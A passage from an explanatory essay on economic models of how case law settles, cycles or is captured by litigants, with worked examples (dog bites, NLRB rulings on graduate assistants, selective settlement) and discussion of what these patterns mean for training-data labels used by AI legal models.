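Suppose there are 0.06 trials per encounter under the other rule and 0.02 under strict liability, and judges are evenly divided, so d is 0.5. Then s is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 75%. Strict liability predominates because encounters under it lead to trial a third as often, so judges who oppose it have fewer chances to remove it.

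If three quarters of judges oppose strict liability, s falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.015), or 50%. The judges' opposition then exactly offsets the advantage strict liability has from being litigated less. If any more judges opposed it, strict liability would become the minority rule. One rule takes over completely only if every judge favours it.

Because b cancels, Miceli concludes that the strength of precedent affects how fast the law changes but not where it ends up. With d at 0.5, the gap between the current share and the final one shrinks by 4% × (1 − b) each period.

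| Chance that a judge follows a precedent he opposes | Time to close half the gap | Average time a jurisdiction keeps strict liability | Average time it keeps the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 173 periods | 1,000 periods | 333 periods |
| 50% | 34 periods | 200 periods | 67 periods |

The result is exact only if the numbers of trials stay the same, and Miceli's model gives a reason to expect them to change. With evenly divided judges, a plaintiff under strict liability wins 95% of the time if b is 90% and 75% of the time if b is 50%. Better odds for plaintiffs encourage them to insist on a trial and encourage potential injurers to take more care, so stronger precedent would change N_S, N_other and therefore the final mix. Miceli (2009), in *Legal Change*, values binding precedent because it restrains biased judges, but in this model it slows down judges who would correct a bad rule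 just as much.

A stable mix can also hide a lot of change. Imagine 4,000 jurisdictions in the first example, with b at 90%. Of the 3,000 with strict liability, about 60 have a trial in each period, 30 of those trials come before a hostile judge, and 3 of those judges change the rule. The other 1,000 jurisdictions also have about 60 trials, and 3 of these jurisdictions switch to strict liability. The national total stays the same, but six jurisdictions have reversed their law, so it has not settled for the people who live there.

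The formula depends only on how often each rule comes to trial, not on efficiency. Strict liability makes people more careful, which reduces accidents, but it also makes victims more likely to win and therefore less willing to settle. In the example, N_other could come from a 20% accident rate and a 30% trial rate, and N_S from rates of 5% and 40%. If strict liability lowered the accident rate only to 18%, N_S would be 0.072, and with evenly divided judges, strict liability's share would settle at about 45%.

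Miceli argues that selection still tends to favor efficient rules, because trials are expensive and the rule that leads to fewer of them saves on that cost. But a rule that prevents enough injuries can be worth its extra trials, and selection would then work against the better rule.

### How biased judges can still improve a rule

The judges in Miceli's model can only keep a rule or overrule it by adopting its opposite. *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) found that overruling leads to unstable rules that rarely converge on efficiency. Courts more often distinguish a precedent by adding a new fact to the test, which gives more reason for optimism that rules will become stable and efficient.

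Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005), in *The Evolution of Precedent*, explain the mechanism with dog bites. In their example, the efficient rule always makes the owners of pit bulls pay, and makes the owners of golden retrievers pay unless the victim provoked the dog. The first case involves an unprovoked golden retriever, and the judge, who dislikes dogs, holds that owners always pay. Later, a golden retriever bites a man who kicked it. An efficiency-minded judge would make an exception for provoked golden retrievers, and the law would then match the efficient rule. A judge who is fond of dogs might excuse the owner of any provoked dog, including a pit bull, and the new rule could easily be worse than the old one.

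*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) turns the story into a model of what happens on average. Two facts matter about each bite: how aggressive the dog was and how crowded the place was. Both are measured from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally common. The owner should pay if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Only the dog's aggressiveness comes up in the first case, so the first judge has to choose a single cut-off for it.

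If he chooses 0.5, the rule gives the wrong answer in 25% of cases. In half of these, it excuses the owner of a gentle dog in a crowded place, and in the other half, it makes the owner of a fierce dog in an empty place pay. A second judge can now distinguish the precedent by also considering how crowded the place was. If he is unbiased, he makes the owners of gentle dogs pay when crowding is at least 0.75 and excuses the owners of fierce dogs when it is below 0.25. The error rate falls to 12.5%.

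Now suppose the second judge thinks wrongly holding an owner liable is four times as bad as wrongly excusing one. He sets the two cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.4. The law still becomes more precise overall, as the error rate falls to 17%, but the errors are no longer balanced. Owners wrongly pay in only 1% of cases and wrongly escape liability in 16%, up from 12.5%, so victims are worse off.

The total falls because judges in this model dislike every error, even one that helps the side they prefer. A judge who cared only about protecting owners would excuse every owner and be wrong half the time. How far the optimistic conclusion applies to real courts depends heavily on whether real judges also dislike errors that help the side they prefer.

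Gennaioli and Shleifer call their main result the Cardozo theorem, after Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge who wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". If judges can distinguish precedents with little effort, doing so improves the law on average, however biased they are. Suppose half of all judges favour victims and would start with a cut-off of 0.2, and the other half favour owners and would start with 0.8. Suppose also that society loses 2 when a judge wrongly excuses an owner and 1 when a judge wrongly charges one.

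| First judge favours | Second judge favours | Cost of errors per 100 bites, one fact | Cost after adding the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Victims | 36 | 24 |
| Victims | Owners | 36 | 45 |
| Owners | Victims | 66 | 24 |
| Owners | Owners | 66 | 45 |
| Average | | 51 | 35 |

In the second row, the change makes the law worse. The general formula shows why the average improves anyway. If A is the first judge's cut-off, then:

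cost after = [A² + (1 − A)²] × cost of the rule the second judge would have set alone

Both judges come from the same pool, so on average the second judge's bias does no more harm than the first's. The part in square brackets measures the benefit of taking a second fact into account. It is never more than 1, and here it is 0.68.

Reaching the ideal rule is much harder. In this model, every judge must be unbiased, distinguishing must take little effort, and both kinds of error must be equally harmful. The last condition is needed because an early judge makes the best rule he can with one fact, and later judges have to build on it. With the figures in the table, an unbiased first judge would choose a cut-off of one third to avoid the more harmful error, but one half would be a better foundation for a rule with two facts. Even if the second judge is also unbiased, the final loss is about 11%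 higher than it needs to be, and no later judge can remove that excess without overruling the first.

If distinguishing a precedent takes a lot of work, the judges who do it will tend to be those who strongly dislike the current rule, often because they are extreme. Some disagreement among judges is useful, since without it nobody may bother to add the second fact to the rule, but too much makes the law more biased and the gain in precision smaller. Gennaioli and Shleifer therefore expect the best results in areas such as contract and company law, where the rules keep changing but judges are not sharply divided. They see a higher risk of the law getting stuck on a bad path in very political areas. Their model leaves out selective litigation, in which interested parties choose the cases that give judges a chance to distinguish.

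### Courts that learn, and stop learning

In *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, Baker and Mezzetti (2010) model unbiased judges who all want the same thing but don't know which rule will achieve it, and finding out takes a lot of resources. Baker and Mezzetti ask whether a well-intentioned court would eventually get the law right.

They place cases on a scale from 0 to 1. The defendant should be liable in cases above some unknown point and not liable in cases below it. A court can investigate a case fully, at a cost of C, and learn which side of the point the case lies on. Or it can decide by analogy with the nearest precedent, which costs nothing but risks an error costing L. Precedents settle the law near the two ends of the scale and leave it uncertain in between.

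A court in this position never investigates everything. A case very close to a precedent almost certainly has the same answer, so investigating it would waste time. In the middle of the uncertain stretch, an analogy is no better than a coin toss, and its expected cost is L/2. If C is no more than L/2, the court keeps investigating and eventually locates the right dividing line. If C is greater, the only reason to investigate is to guide future cases. That benefit shrinks as the uncertain stretch gets shorter, and the court stops once the length of the stretch is no more than:

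4 · (1 − δ) · (2C − L) / (δ · L)

Here δ is the weight the court gives to the next period relative to the present one. If L is 1, C is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, the court stops refining the rule when the uncertain stretch covers about 9% of the scale. If C is 1 instead, it stops at about 44%. It then draws a line through the middle of that stretch and decides every later case by precedent, knowing that some decisions are probably wrong.

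Baker and Mezzetti suggest the contract doctrine of impossibility as a real example. It excuses a party from performing a contract when performance has become impossible. None of the economic justifications scholars have offered for it fits the decided cases well. Companies can allocate most such risks in their contracts, so errors in the doctrine do little harm and courts have had little reason to refine it.

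The law can also reverse itself before it settles. Baker and Mezzetti imagine a series of claims by people injured while trespassing at a sand pit. The owner is not liable to drunken teenagers who got past a tall fence with warning signs (0.2 on the scale), but is liable to preschool children who got past a badly maintained one (0.8). The court investigates cases between 0.4 and 0.6 and decides the rest by analogy, so it would hold the owner liable in a case at 0.62.

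The next case, at 0.58, involves eleven-year-olds who climbed a fence of above-average height. The court investigates and finds the owner not liable. The uncertain stretch now runs from 0.58 to 0.8, and the court decides to investigate only cases between 0.64 and 0.74. If ten-year-olds then climb a similar fence, at 0.62, the owner wins a case he would have lost shortly before. The court would then be treating two similar cases differently because of what it learned between them.

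This model of steady learning makes strong assumptions: a single court never changes its aims, its investigations are always accurate, and the right dividing line never moves. If social conditions do move the line after the court has stopped investigating, the settled rule becomes increasingly wrong, and nothing in the model prompts the court to investigate again.

### Convergence in a stream of labels

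*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) treats decided cases as labelled data points from which lower courts learn a rule, much as a reward model learns from a set of judgments. The different ways law might settle would look different in such data.

If the law settles as in Miceli's model, the labels give a misleading picture of it. In the example with 4,000 jurisdictions, three quarters have strict liability, but each rule produces about 60 trials per period. A developer who pooled the judgments would wrongly conclude that the two rules were equally common. In the steady state, the share of trials held under strict liability is always 1 − d, which depends on the judges' views and not on how many jurisdictions have the rule. The developer needs the latest ruling from each jurisdiction to find out what the law is. Constant totals over several periods are not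 enough to show that the doctrine has settled.

Distinguishing changes a limited and recognisable set of labels. When the unbiased second judge adds the crowd to the dog-bite rule, the correct answer changes in 25% of cases, all involving gentle dogs in crowded places or fierce dogs in nearly empty ones. A developer could relabel these cases and keep the rest, but only if the data set records where the bite happened, which the first judge had no reason to mention. Facts extracted from old judgments will often lack details that matter later, so some labels may be impossible to update.

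Under Baker and Mezzetti's assumptions, the law can still converge despite reversals, as long as they fall within a shrinking range. The case at 0.58 reverses the answer only for cases between 0.6 and 0.64. Within that range, it affects only cases that the court would have decided by analogy, because an investigated result never changes in this model. Real courts overturn even carefully reasoned decisions, but a developer might still reasonably expect a label from a fully argued case to last longer than one from a brief application of precedent.

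When a doctrine produces few new judgments and no reversals, it is hard to tell why. The courts may have reached a good rule, or it may be one of Landes and Posner's dormant rules, which people obey and settle around because a trial is not worth the cost. The courts may also have stopped refining the rule. In that case, every new label would agree with the old ones, and a model could learn to predict them perfectly, including the wrong ones.

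## Why legal rules might swing back and forth

A court that overrules a precedent discards the old rule completely, and a later court can restore it by overruling the new one. Gennaioli and Shleifer built their model of overruling to find out whether such reversals ever stop. Judges in the model can either keep the existing rule or replace it, but they cannot distinguish a precedent by adding a new fact to the test.

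### The overruling model

The cases again involve dog bites, but courts can consider only one fact, the dog's aggressiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The first judge sets a cut-off, and the owners of dogs at or above it have to pay. A high cut-off wrongly excuses many owners, and a low one wrongly makes many pay.

A judge's bias, b, is how many times worse he thinks it is to charge an owner wrongly than to excuse one wrongly. It determines the cut-off he prefers:

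preferred cut-off = b / (1 + b)

A judge with a b of 1 chooses 0.5. A judge who favours owners, with a b of 3, chooses 0.75, and one who favours victims, with a b of 1/3, chooses 0.25.

A later judge who dislikes the rule has to research and write a justification for changing it, persuade colleagues and risk criticism. The model combines these burdens into a fixed effort cost, k. Leaving the old rule in place costs the judge half the square of the gap between its cut-off and his own, so he overrules when:

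(existing cut-off − preferred cut-off)² ≥ 2k

If k is 0.02, the gap has to be at least 0.2. Suppose the two kinds of error are equally harmful, so the best cut-off is 0.5. Suppose also that there are three kinds of judge. Moderates have a b of 1, judges who favour owners have a b of π, and judges who favour victims have a b of 1/π. Gennaioli and Shleifer call π the polarisation of the judges.

| Polarisation | Cut-offs the two biased groups prefer | What happens to the law |
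|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.45 and 0.55 | The first rule stays for ever |
| 2 | 0.33 and 0.67 | Opposed judges overrule each other, unless the first rule was moderate |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.75 | All three rules alternate |

The gap between the two biased groups is (π − 1)/(π + 1), which reaches 0.2 when π is 1.5. Up to that point, no judge finds overruling worth the effort. The gap between a biased judge and a moderate is half as large and reaches 0.2 when π is about 2.33. Above that level, moderates and biased judges overrule each other.

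Polarisation also affects how long each rule lasts. Suppose 40% of judges are moderate and 30% belong to each of the two biased groups. At a polarisation of 2, only judges who favour victims will replace a rule that favours owners, so the rule lasts about 3.3 reviews on average. At 3, moderates will replace it too, so it lasts about 1.4 reviews on average.

The reversals do not improve the law on average. At a polarisation of 3, the moderate rule is wrong in 25% of cases and each biased rule in about 31%. The long-run average is about 29%, the same as if no judge could overrule the first one. Errors fall when a moderate judge replaces a biased rule, but biased judges are just as ready to replace the moderate rule.

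The law can settle on the best rule if moderates find overruling easier than biased judges do. For example, overruling might take an effort of 0.01 for moderates and 0.02 for biased judges. At a polarisation of 2, moderates would then replace either biased rule, and biased judges would leave the moderate rule in place. At a polarisation of 3, biased judges would overrule it again. But Gennaioli and Shleifer think that in some areas of law, the most biased judges are more likely to be the most eager to change the rules.

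Judges may also moderate their rulings if they care whether later judges uphold them. In a model by Whitman that Depoorter and Rubin summarise, a judge gains reputation if the next judge upholds his ruling and loses it otherwise. The law converges when judges are not very divided, because even a judge who dislikes a precedent follows it for fear that the next judge will reject his ruling, but the law oscillates between two rules when judges are more divided.

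Good evidence supports the overruling model's assumption about who overrules. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite studies finding that the US Supreme Court overrules precedents that conflict with its political orientation, and that justices with extreme views vote against precedent more often than those in the centre. But this evidence doesn't show that the same rules keep coming back.

### Why selective litigation does not stop the swings

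Rubin and Priest argued that bad rules reach court more often than good ones, which gives judges more chances to replace them. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that this is not enough to make the law converge when the parties know the views of the court that will hear the appeal.

Suppose the current rule favours victims and a court sympathetic to owners is sitting. The owner thinks his lawyers have a good chance of presenting the stronger argument for change, and the victim thinks that chance is lower. As in Priest's model, they go to court if the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the damages, is larger than the combined cost of the appeal. With the damages fixed, owners will therefore challenge an efficient rule before a sympathetic court just as they would an inefficient one.

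If the two estimates are too close, nobody appeals and the first rule stays forever. Otherwise, one of the many owners with a dispute eventually presents an argument strong enough to make overruling easy, and the law swings as if k were zero. Even the mildly divided judges in the first row of the table would then replace each other's rules.

Priest's argument relied on bad rules raising the amount at stake. But biased judges may also award extreme damages, which gives parties more reason to litigate before them. Rubin's argument relied on parties who care about future disputes, but those parties have less reason to spend money litigating for a better rule if the next court is likely to discard it.

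### Majorities that go round in circles

In the overruling model, the rule changes because a different judge hears the case. *Ways of Criticizing the Court* (Easterbrook, 1982) explains how a court that decides by majority vote could keep reversing itself even if its members and their views stayed the same.

His example is a hypothetical panel of three judges who have each carefully studied the US Constitution's ban on laws "respecting an establishment of religion". Judge 1 thinks it forbids all public aid to religion. Judge 2 would balance a law's purpose, its effect on religion and how far it entangles the state with religious bodies. Judge 3 would uphold any law that treats religious and non-religious groups alike.

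| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | No aid | Balancing | Neutrality |
| Second choice | Neutrality | No aid | Balancing |
| Third choice | Balancing | Neutrality | No aid |

Judge 1 prefers either of the clear rules to balancing because he thinks balancing draws courts into details that legislatures should settle.

Whichever rule the panel adopts, two of its three judges would vote to replace it. Judges 2 and 3 would replace "no aid" with balancing, Judges 1 and 3 would replace balancing with neutrality, and Judges 1 and 2 would replace neutrality with "no aid". Easterbrook describes nine justices in three equal groups, but the result is the same.

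The cycle would disappear if Judge 3 preferred "no aid" to balancing, because "no aid" would then beat both alternatives and the panel could settle on it. A cycle cannot arise over a single cut-off like the one for dog bites, because each judge prefers cut-offs closer to his own, so the middle judge's choice beats any other. Cycles are therefore more likely when judges disagree about what kind of test to use than when they disagree about how strict it should be.

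Lax (2007) is more optimistic in *Constructing Legal Rules on Appellate Courts*. He models a rule as a way of deciding possible cases and shows that some rule will reflect the majority's views, even if no single judge is in the middle. The panel above illustrates why this might work. Suppose a state pays the bus fares of pupils at all schools, including religious ones. Judge 1 would strike the law down and Judge 3 would uphold it, so Judge 2 decides the case. Whenever Judges 1 and 3 disagree in this way, the result would follow the balancing test, even though two judges would vote to abandon it.

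The winner of a case can therefore be easier to predict than the rule the court announces. *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, by Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, also finds that the middle judge's vote determines who wins, although judges do not always vote for the side they think should win. In an area like this, a label that records only the result could stay accurate longer than one that records the rule. The opposite happened in the Chinese embezzlement cases, where the article number stayed the same but the correct sentence changed.

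### When the order of the cases decides

Precedent can stop a voting cycle by preventing lawyers from reviving a rule the court has already rejected. Easterbrook points out that the surviving rule then depends on which rules the lawyers happened to argue for first.

| Rules argued in the first case | Winner | Rule argued in the second case | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid and neutrality | No aid | Balancing | Balancing |
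| Balancing and neutrality | Neutrality | No aid | No aid |
| No aid and balancing | Balancing | Neutrality | Neutrality |

The same three judges end up with three different rules, an effect economists call path dependence. In each row, the final rule is the one nobody argued for in the first case.

The order of the questions can matter in the same way. Easterbrook imagines that three justices believe the Constitution protects privacy broadly, three believe it never protects sexual matters, and three would balance privacy against other interests. The last three would protect abortion but not all consensual sexual conduct. The other six think the Constitution must protect both or neither.

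If abortion comes first, the court protects it by six votes to three, then treats sexual conduct the same way and protects that too. If sexual conduct comes first, the court refuses to protect either.

The real Supreme Court followed neither path. It recognised a right to abortion in 1973 but upheld a law against sodomy in 1986, so a court can avoid the effects of an early case by distinguishing later cases from it.

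Path-dependent law settles on one rule, whereas law that cycles keeps changing. An AI model trained on the settled rule will stay up to date, but that rule may have survived only because one dispute reached court before another. The overruling model has a similar outcome when polarisation is below 1.5, because the first judge's preference remains the law for ever.

A court that follows precedent less strictly to escape an accidental rule may restart the cycle. Easterbrook thought the Supreme Court applied precedent so loosely that it hardly counted as a doctrine.

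### The labor board and graduate students

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a US federal agency, has repeatedly changed its position on whether graduate students paid to teach or do research are employees. The board decides disputes about union rights at private employers, including private universities. It has up to five members, and the president appoints them to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. The statute it applies covers "any employee", and its list of exceptions does not mention students.

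The board ruled in 1974 that research assistants at Stanford were primarily students and therefore not employees. In a 2000 case about New York University, it held for the first time that certain graduate assistants were employees, because they worked under the university's control in return for pay.

The board overruled that decision in 2004 in a case about Brown University. The majority reasoned that the students' relationship with the university was mainly educational and that collective bargaining might intrude on it (NLRB, 2004). The vote was three to two. *No Deal* (Boutilier, 2004) reported that it followed party lines, with Republican appointees in the majority. A union election for about 450 assistants at Brown had taken place in December 2001. The board had impounded the ballots while it considered the case, and its decision made them irrelevant.

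In 2016, the board overruled *Brown* in a case about Columbia University. By then it had three Democrats and one Republican, who was the only dissenter, according to Fortune (2016). The majority said in *The Trustees of Columbia University in the City of New York* (NLRB, 2016) that the 2000 board and the dissenters in the 2004 *Brown* decision had been right.

The new rule differed slightly from the 2000 rule. The 2000 decision had left in place the 1974 ruling on research assistants, which *Columbia* overruled. *Columbia* also covered undergraduate assistants. The NLRB's 2019 fact sheet *Are Students at Private Colleges and Universities "Employees" Under the Act?* reports three reversals in all.

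The fact sheet accompanied an attempt at a fourth change. In September 2019, with Republicans again in the majority, the board proposed a regulation that would have excluded students who work in connection with their studies. It argued that a general regulation would give universities and students more certainty than further case-by-case decisions. The board withdrew the proposal in March 2021, after a change of president. A data set containing only the board's case decisions would include neither the proposal nor its withdrawal.

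A fourth reversal became more likely in 2026. In August, the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would begin rethinking union-friendly precedents. In September, the board overruled the first of these, a precedent on how far employers may discipline workers for outbursts. The same month, a regional official relied on *Columbia* to order a union election for 436 resident assistants at Stanford, who help run student housing. Stanford asked the board to review the order and overrule *Columbia*.

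The union withdrew its petition in October so that the board would have no case in which to do this. Stanford continued with its request, but the board dismissed it in November (Tu, 2026, *Labor Board dismisses request to reconsider Columbia ruling*). *Columbia* was therefore still the law in early December 2026, although OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* described it as a potential target. In February, a Cornell doctoral student who objects to being represented by a union had also asked the board's general counsel to have *Columbia* reconsidered.

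The reversals of 2004 and 2016 fit the overruling model well. The relevant words of the statute stayed the same, and each time a new majority with different views replaced the rule. But a new majority is not always enough. The board also needs a suitable case, and since 2016 unions have avoided giving it one. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, some party always brings the challenge if the stakes are high enough, so the model probably overstates how quickly a rule falls after the majority changes.

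The board's history is weaker evidence about ordinary courts, because the majority on a court changes more slowly. Board members serve short terms, whereas US federal judges usually serve for life.

### The objection that courts seldom overrule

Gennaioli and Shleifer acknowledge that courts distinguish precedents much more often than they overrule them. Their Cardozo theorem holds that distinguishing improves the law on average, even when judges are biased. If most legal change happens this way, large swings should be uncommon.

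Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, develop the objection further. A judge has to present his decision as consistent with earlier ones, and this gets harder the further he departs from them. They therefore replace the fixed effort cost with one that rises with the square of the change. Each judge then moves the cut-off only part of the way toward the one he prefers:

new cut-off = (preferred cut-off + c × old cut-off) / (1 + c)

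The parameter c measures how quickly the cost rises. If c is 4, a judge who prefers 0.75 and inherits a cut-off of 0.5 moves it only to 0.55. The next judge may move it back. The law fluctuates around the judges' average view, and its variance is the variance of their preferences divided by 1 + 2c. When c is 4, the law's typical distance from that average is a third of what it would be if every judge imposed their own rule.

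When the law changes gradually, a developer should expect most old labels to stay correct and only those near the boundary to be unreliable. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.55 changes the answer in 5% of cases, all involving moderately aggressive dogs, whereas overruling a cut-off of 0.25 in favour of 0.75 changes it in half of all cases.

The rule still never settles completely while judges can consider only one fact. Fernandez and Ponzetto find that if judges can also consider the second fact, the law gradually reaches the ideal rule and stays there, because the judges in their model all dislike every error, however biased they are. The law is less likely to settle this way in disputes where people disagree about what counts as an error, such as whether teaching assistants should have the right to bargain.

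The number of overrulings can also understate how much the law swings. Fernandez and Ponzetto note that judges may distinguish a case on procedural or conceptual grounds, or on facts unrelated to which rule is efficient. If judges could do this as easily for a large change as for a small one, distinguishing would have the same effect as overruling. The old precedent would formally remain in force while courts decided new cases the other way.

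The objection is strong enough to suggest that cycling is the exception in most areas of law. It is weaker where judges are sharply divided, since Gennaioli and Shleifer predict the most volatility there, and for bodies like the labor board that can easily discard their own precedents.

### Cycling in a stream of labels

In the simplest cycle, the labels for one question stay the same for years, then all change at once, and later change back. For example, the labor board classified graduate teaching assistants as employees from 2000 to 2004, as non-employees from 2004 to 2016, and as employees again since then.

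If a developer pools these labels without dates, the board's reversals look like uncertainty. Suppose a data set contains the same number of comparisons for each year from late 2000 to late 2026. The board's answer was "yes" for about 14 of those years and "no" for 12, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives "yes" a probability of about 54%. The reward model scores the two answers almost equally, even though the board had a definite answer at any given time.

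The text of the decisions is better evidence of a swing than the labels are. A court or agency that is returning to an earlier rule is likely to cite that rule with approval, as the board did in 2004 and 2016. In 2016 it also agreed with the dissenters in the decision it overruled. Close votes that divide the same way each time are another sign, especially if each reversal follows a change in membership. In such an area, the current members' views may predict the next decision better than the latest precedent does.

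In a voting cycle, the announced rule could change while the court's membership stayed the same and most results still followed the middle judge's view. The gradual change that Fernandez and Ponzetto describe would produce conflicting labels near the boundary and consistent ones elsewhere. Path dependence might not be visible in the labels, because they would all agree after the first few cases.

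Cycles are hardest to recognise between reversals, when the labels look the same as those of a settled doctrine. A developer who checked the labor board's rule in 2015 would have found that *Brown* had stood for eleven years, but the board overruled it in the summer of 2016.

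## Who decides which cases reach judgment

When the union at Stanford withdrew its petition, it gave up its chance to represent the resident assistants, at least for now, but it helped keep the *Columbia* rule in place for every other private university. Parties who can make such choices repeatedly can influence a doctrine without persuading a judge. They have captured the doctrine if their choices steadily move it toward their own interests.

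### Playing for rules

Some parties are much better placed to do this than others. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) calls a party that rarely goes to court a one-shotter and a party that has many similar cases over time a repeat player. A person injured in a car crash is usually a one-shotter, and the insurer on the other side is a repeat player. The injured person may have a lot at stake in the claim, while the insurer has little at stake in any single case and can plan for future ones.

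Repeat players write the standard contracts, know the court staff and have specialists on hand. They can also "play for rules", in Galanter's phrase. A lawsuit can produce both money and a precedent, but a one-shotter has no use for the precedent. Suppose a claim is worth 10,000, the insurer has a 70% chance of losing, and a loss would cost it another 200,000 in later cases. A trial would cost the insurer 147,000 on average, before legal fees. The insurer is better off paying the full 10,000 to settle, and the claimant has no financial reason to refuse. Galanter expects repeat players to settle the cases likely to produce bad rules and fight the ones likely to produce good rules, so that precedents come to favor them.

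The US government is an extreme repeat player, and Galanter cites figures on its appeals to the Supreme Court. The Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes there, approved appeals in about a tenth of the cases it lost and could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Despite being more selective, the government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the two thirds that appellants won in general. When the other side appealed, the government's record was more unusual. It won 56% of those cases in the mid-1960s, when a party defending an appeal normally won about a third. The government had less control over which of these cases arose, so skilled lawyers and the Court's trust in them probably mattered at least as much as selection.

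Galanter qualifies his argument by noting that few lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rule is, and that even a rich company cannot fight every case. Its employees also have their own interests. An insurance manager may take a large claim to trial because approving a large settlement would be worse for his career, even if settling would be better for the company.

In *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, Albiston (1999) studied judicial opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a 1993 US statute that lets many workers take unpaid leave for illness or a new child. A worker who gets her job back in a settlement has used the statute successfully, but the court that hears the next case never learns of her success. Albiston calls this "losing by winning". Early opinions may matter most, because later judges build on them.

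### What selective settlement does to the labels

Suppose a firm has 100 disputes with its customers. Under the current rule, a court would decide 50 for the firm and 50 for the customer. The firm's lawyers can tell which are which, and they settle 40 of the 50 they would lose. The remaining 60 disputes go to judgment, and the firm wins 50 of them, or 83%. A model trained only on these judgments learns that the law favours the firm in 83% of disputes, when the true figure is 50%.

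If f is the share of disputes in which the law favours the firm, and s is the share of its losing disputes that it settles, then:

share of judgments for the firm = f / [f + (1 − f) · (1 − s)]

If the law favours the firm in half of its disputes (f = 0.5), the firm wins 67% of judgments when it settles half of the disputes it would lose, and 95% when it settles 95% of them. A firm that settled nothing would also win 83% of its judgments if the law favoured it in 83% of disputes, so a developer cannot work out f from the judgments alone.

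A reward model that uses the facts of each case would do better than one that learns only the overall rate, because the ten customer wins still show what a bad case for the firm looks like. But those ten may be unusual. If the firm settled every claim about hidden fees, the data would contain no rulings on them, and the model would have to extrapolate from the cases the firm chose to fight. A developer who knew the settlement rate could count each customer win five times to restore the 50 to 50 balance. But firms usually keep settlements confidential, and reweighting can't supply rulings on a kind of dispute that never reached judgment.

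More cases drop out between trial and publication. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (Siegelman and Donohue, 1990) compares published and unpublished employment discrimination cases. In this area, disputes that end early seem to outnumber appeals by an especially wide margin. A data set of published appeals therefore contains only the cases left after several rounds of selection, and the parties control most of those rounds.

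In the example so far, a customer who took a hidden-fee claim to court would still win. The model is wrong about the law, but it isn't stale, because the rule hasn't changed since the developer collected the data. Better data would fix the error.

Capture begins when judges make the same mistake as the model. Suppose they read the 60 judgments, conclude that the firm's practices are generally fair, and start ruling for the firm in 10 disputes it would previously have lost. The firm would now win 60 out of 100 disputes if they all went to judgment. If it still settles four fifths of those it would lose, it wins 60 of 68 judgments, or 88%. A model that predicts a win for the firm in one of those 10 disputes is now correct about the law in force. More complete data would only confirm that prediction, so the developer has to decide whether the model should follow a change in the law that the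 firm helped to bring about.

The two problems look almost identical in the labels, because the firm's share rises only from 83% to 88%. They differ in how a court would decide the kind of dispute the firm settles. If experienced lawyers still expect the customer to win such a dispute, the sample is skewed but the rule has not changed.

### Why tried cases are often the close ones

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that plaintiffs should win about half of all trials, whatever the rule is. If both sides can see who would win, they settle and save the cost of a trial, so the cases that remain are as uncertain as a coin toss. Hylton (2005), in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, gives a simple version. Each side predicts who will win, and they go to trial only if both expect victory. If a claim has a chance P of succeeding, and each side independently predicts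 a win for the plaintiff with probability P, the chance of a trial is:

P · (1 − P)

This is highest when P is one half. With 100 disputes at each of three levels of strength, the results are symmetrical.

| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Disputes | Trials | Plaintiff wins at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Total | 300 | 43 | 21.5 |

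A change in the rule may leave the win rate where it was, so a developer who tracks only the win rate could miss the change. Suppose a shop is liable if a customer slips on a spill that staff have left for more than 30 minutes. Claims over spills left for five minutes or three hours settle, while those near 30 minutes go to trial, where plaintiffs win about half. If the court shortens the limit to ten minutes, the contested cases become those near ten minutes, and plaintiffs still win about half.

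The 50% result depends on the mix of claims. If the table had three times as many strong claims, plaintiffs would win 62% of the trials. The win rate is closer to 50% when the parties predict accurately, because they then disagree only about cases very close to the line. The 50% result also requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. Hylton confirms that a defendant with more to lose than the plaintiff should win more than half of trials, which is why the firm in the settlement example could win 83%.

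Close cases are useful for locating a legal boundary precisely, but they are poor training for ordinary questions. The spill cases would give a model many examples of disputes about 25 and 35 minutes and hardly any about three hours. Most people who ask an assistant for legal advice probably have fairly clear cases, which rarely reach a judge.

### When one side knows more

In Hylton's own model, the law could lean toward one side without a biased judge or a campaign, because only one party knows whether the defendant broke the rule. In a typical malpractice case, the doctor knows whether she was careless, while the patient knows only that he was injured.

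Let W be the chance that the doctor was negligent, Q₁ the chance that a court wrongly clears a negligent doctor, and Q₂ the chance that it wrongly condemns a careful one. The patient's estimate of his chance of winning is:

W · (1 − Q₁) + (1 − W) · Q₂

If W is 0.5 and courts make each kind of mistake 10% of the time, the patient expects to win half the time. A careful doctor puts the patient's chance of winning at 10%, and a negligent one puts it at 90%. Suppose the damages are 100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides 30,000 in total. By Priest's formula, the careful doctor goes to trial because the gap of 0.4 between his estimate and the patient's, multiplied by the damages, is 40,000, which is more than the trial would cost. The negligent doctor settles because he rates the patient's chance higher than the patient does.

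Both sides also make random errors when they predict the verdict, so a few negligent doctors will go to trial and some careful ones will settle. Suppose patients bring 100 claims, half of them against negligent doctors, and 60% of the claims against careful doctors reach trial but only 20% of those against negligent ones do. That gives 30 trials of careful doctors and 10 of negligent ones. If patients win 3 of the first group and 9 of the second, they win 30% of trials, although 50% of the doctors they sued were negligent.

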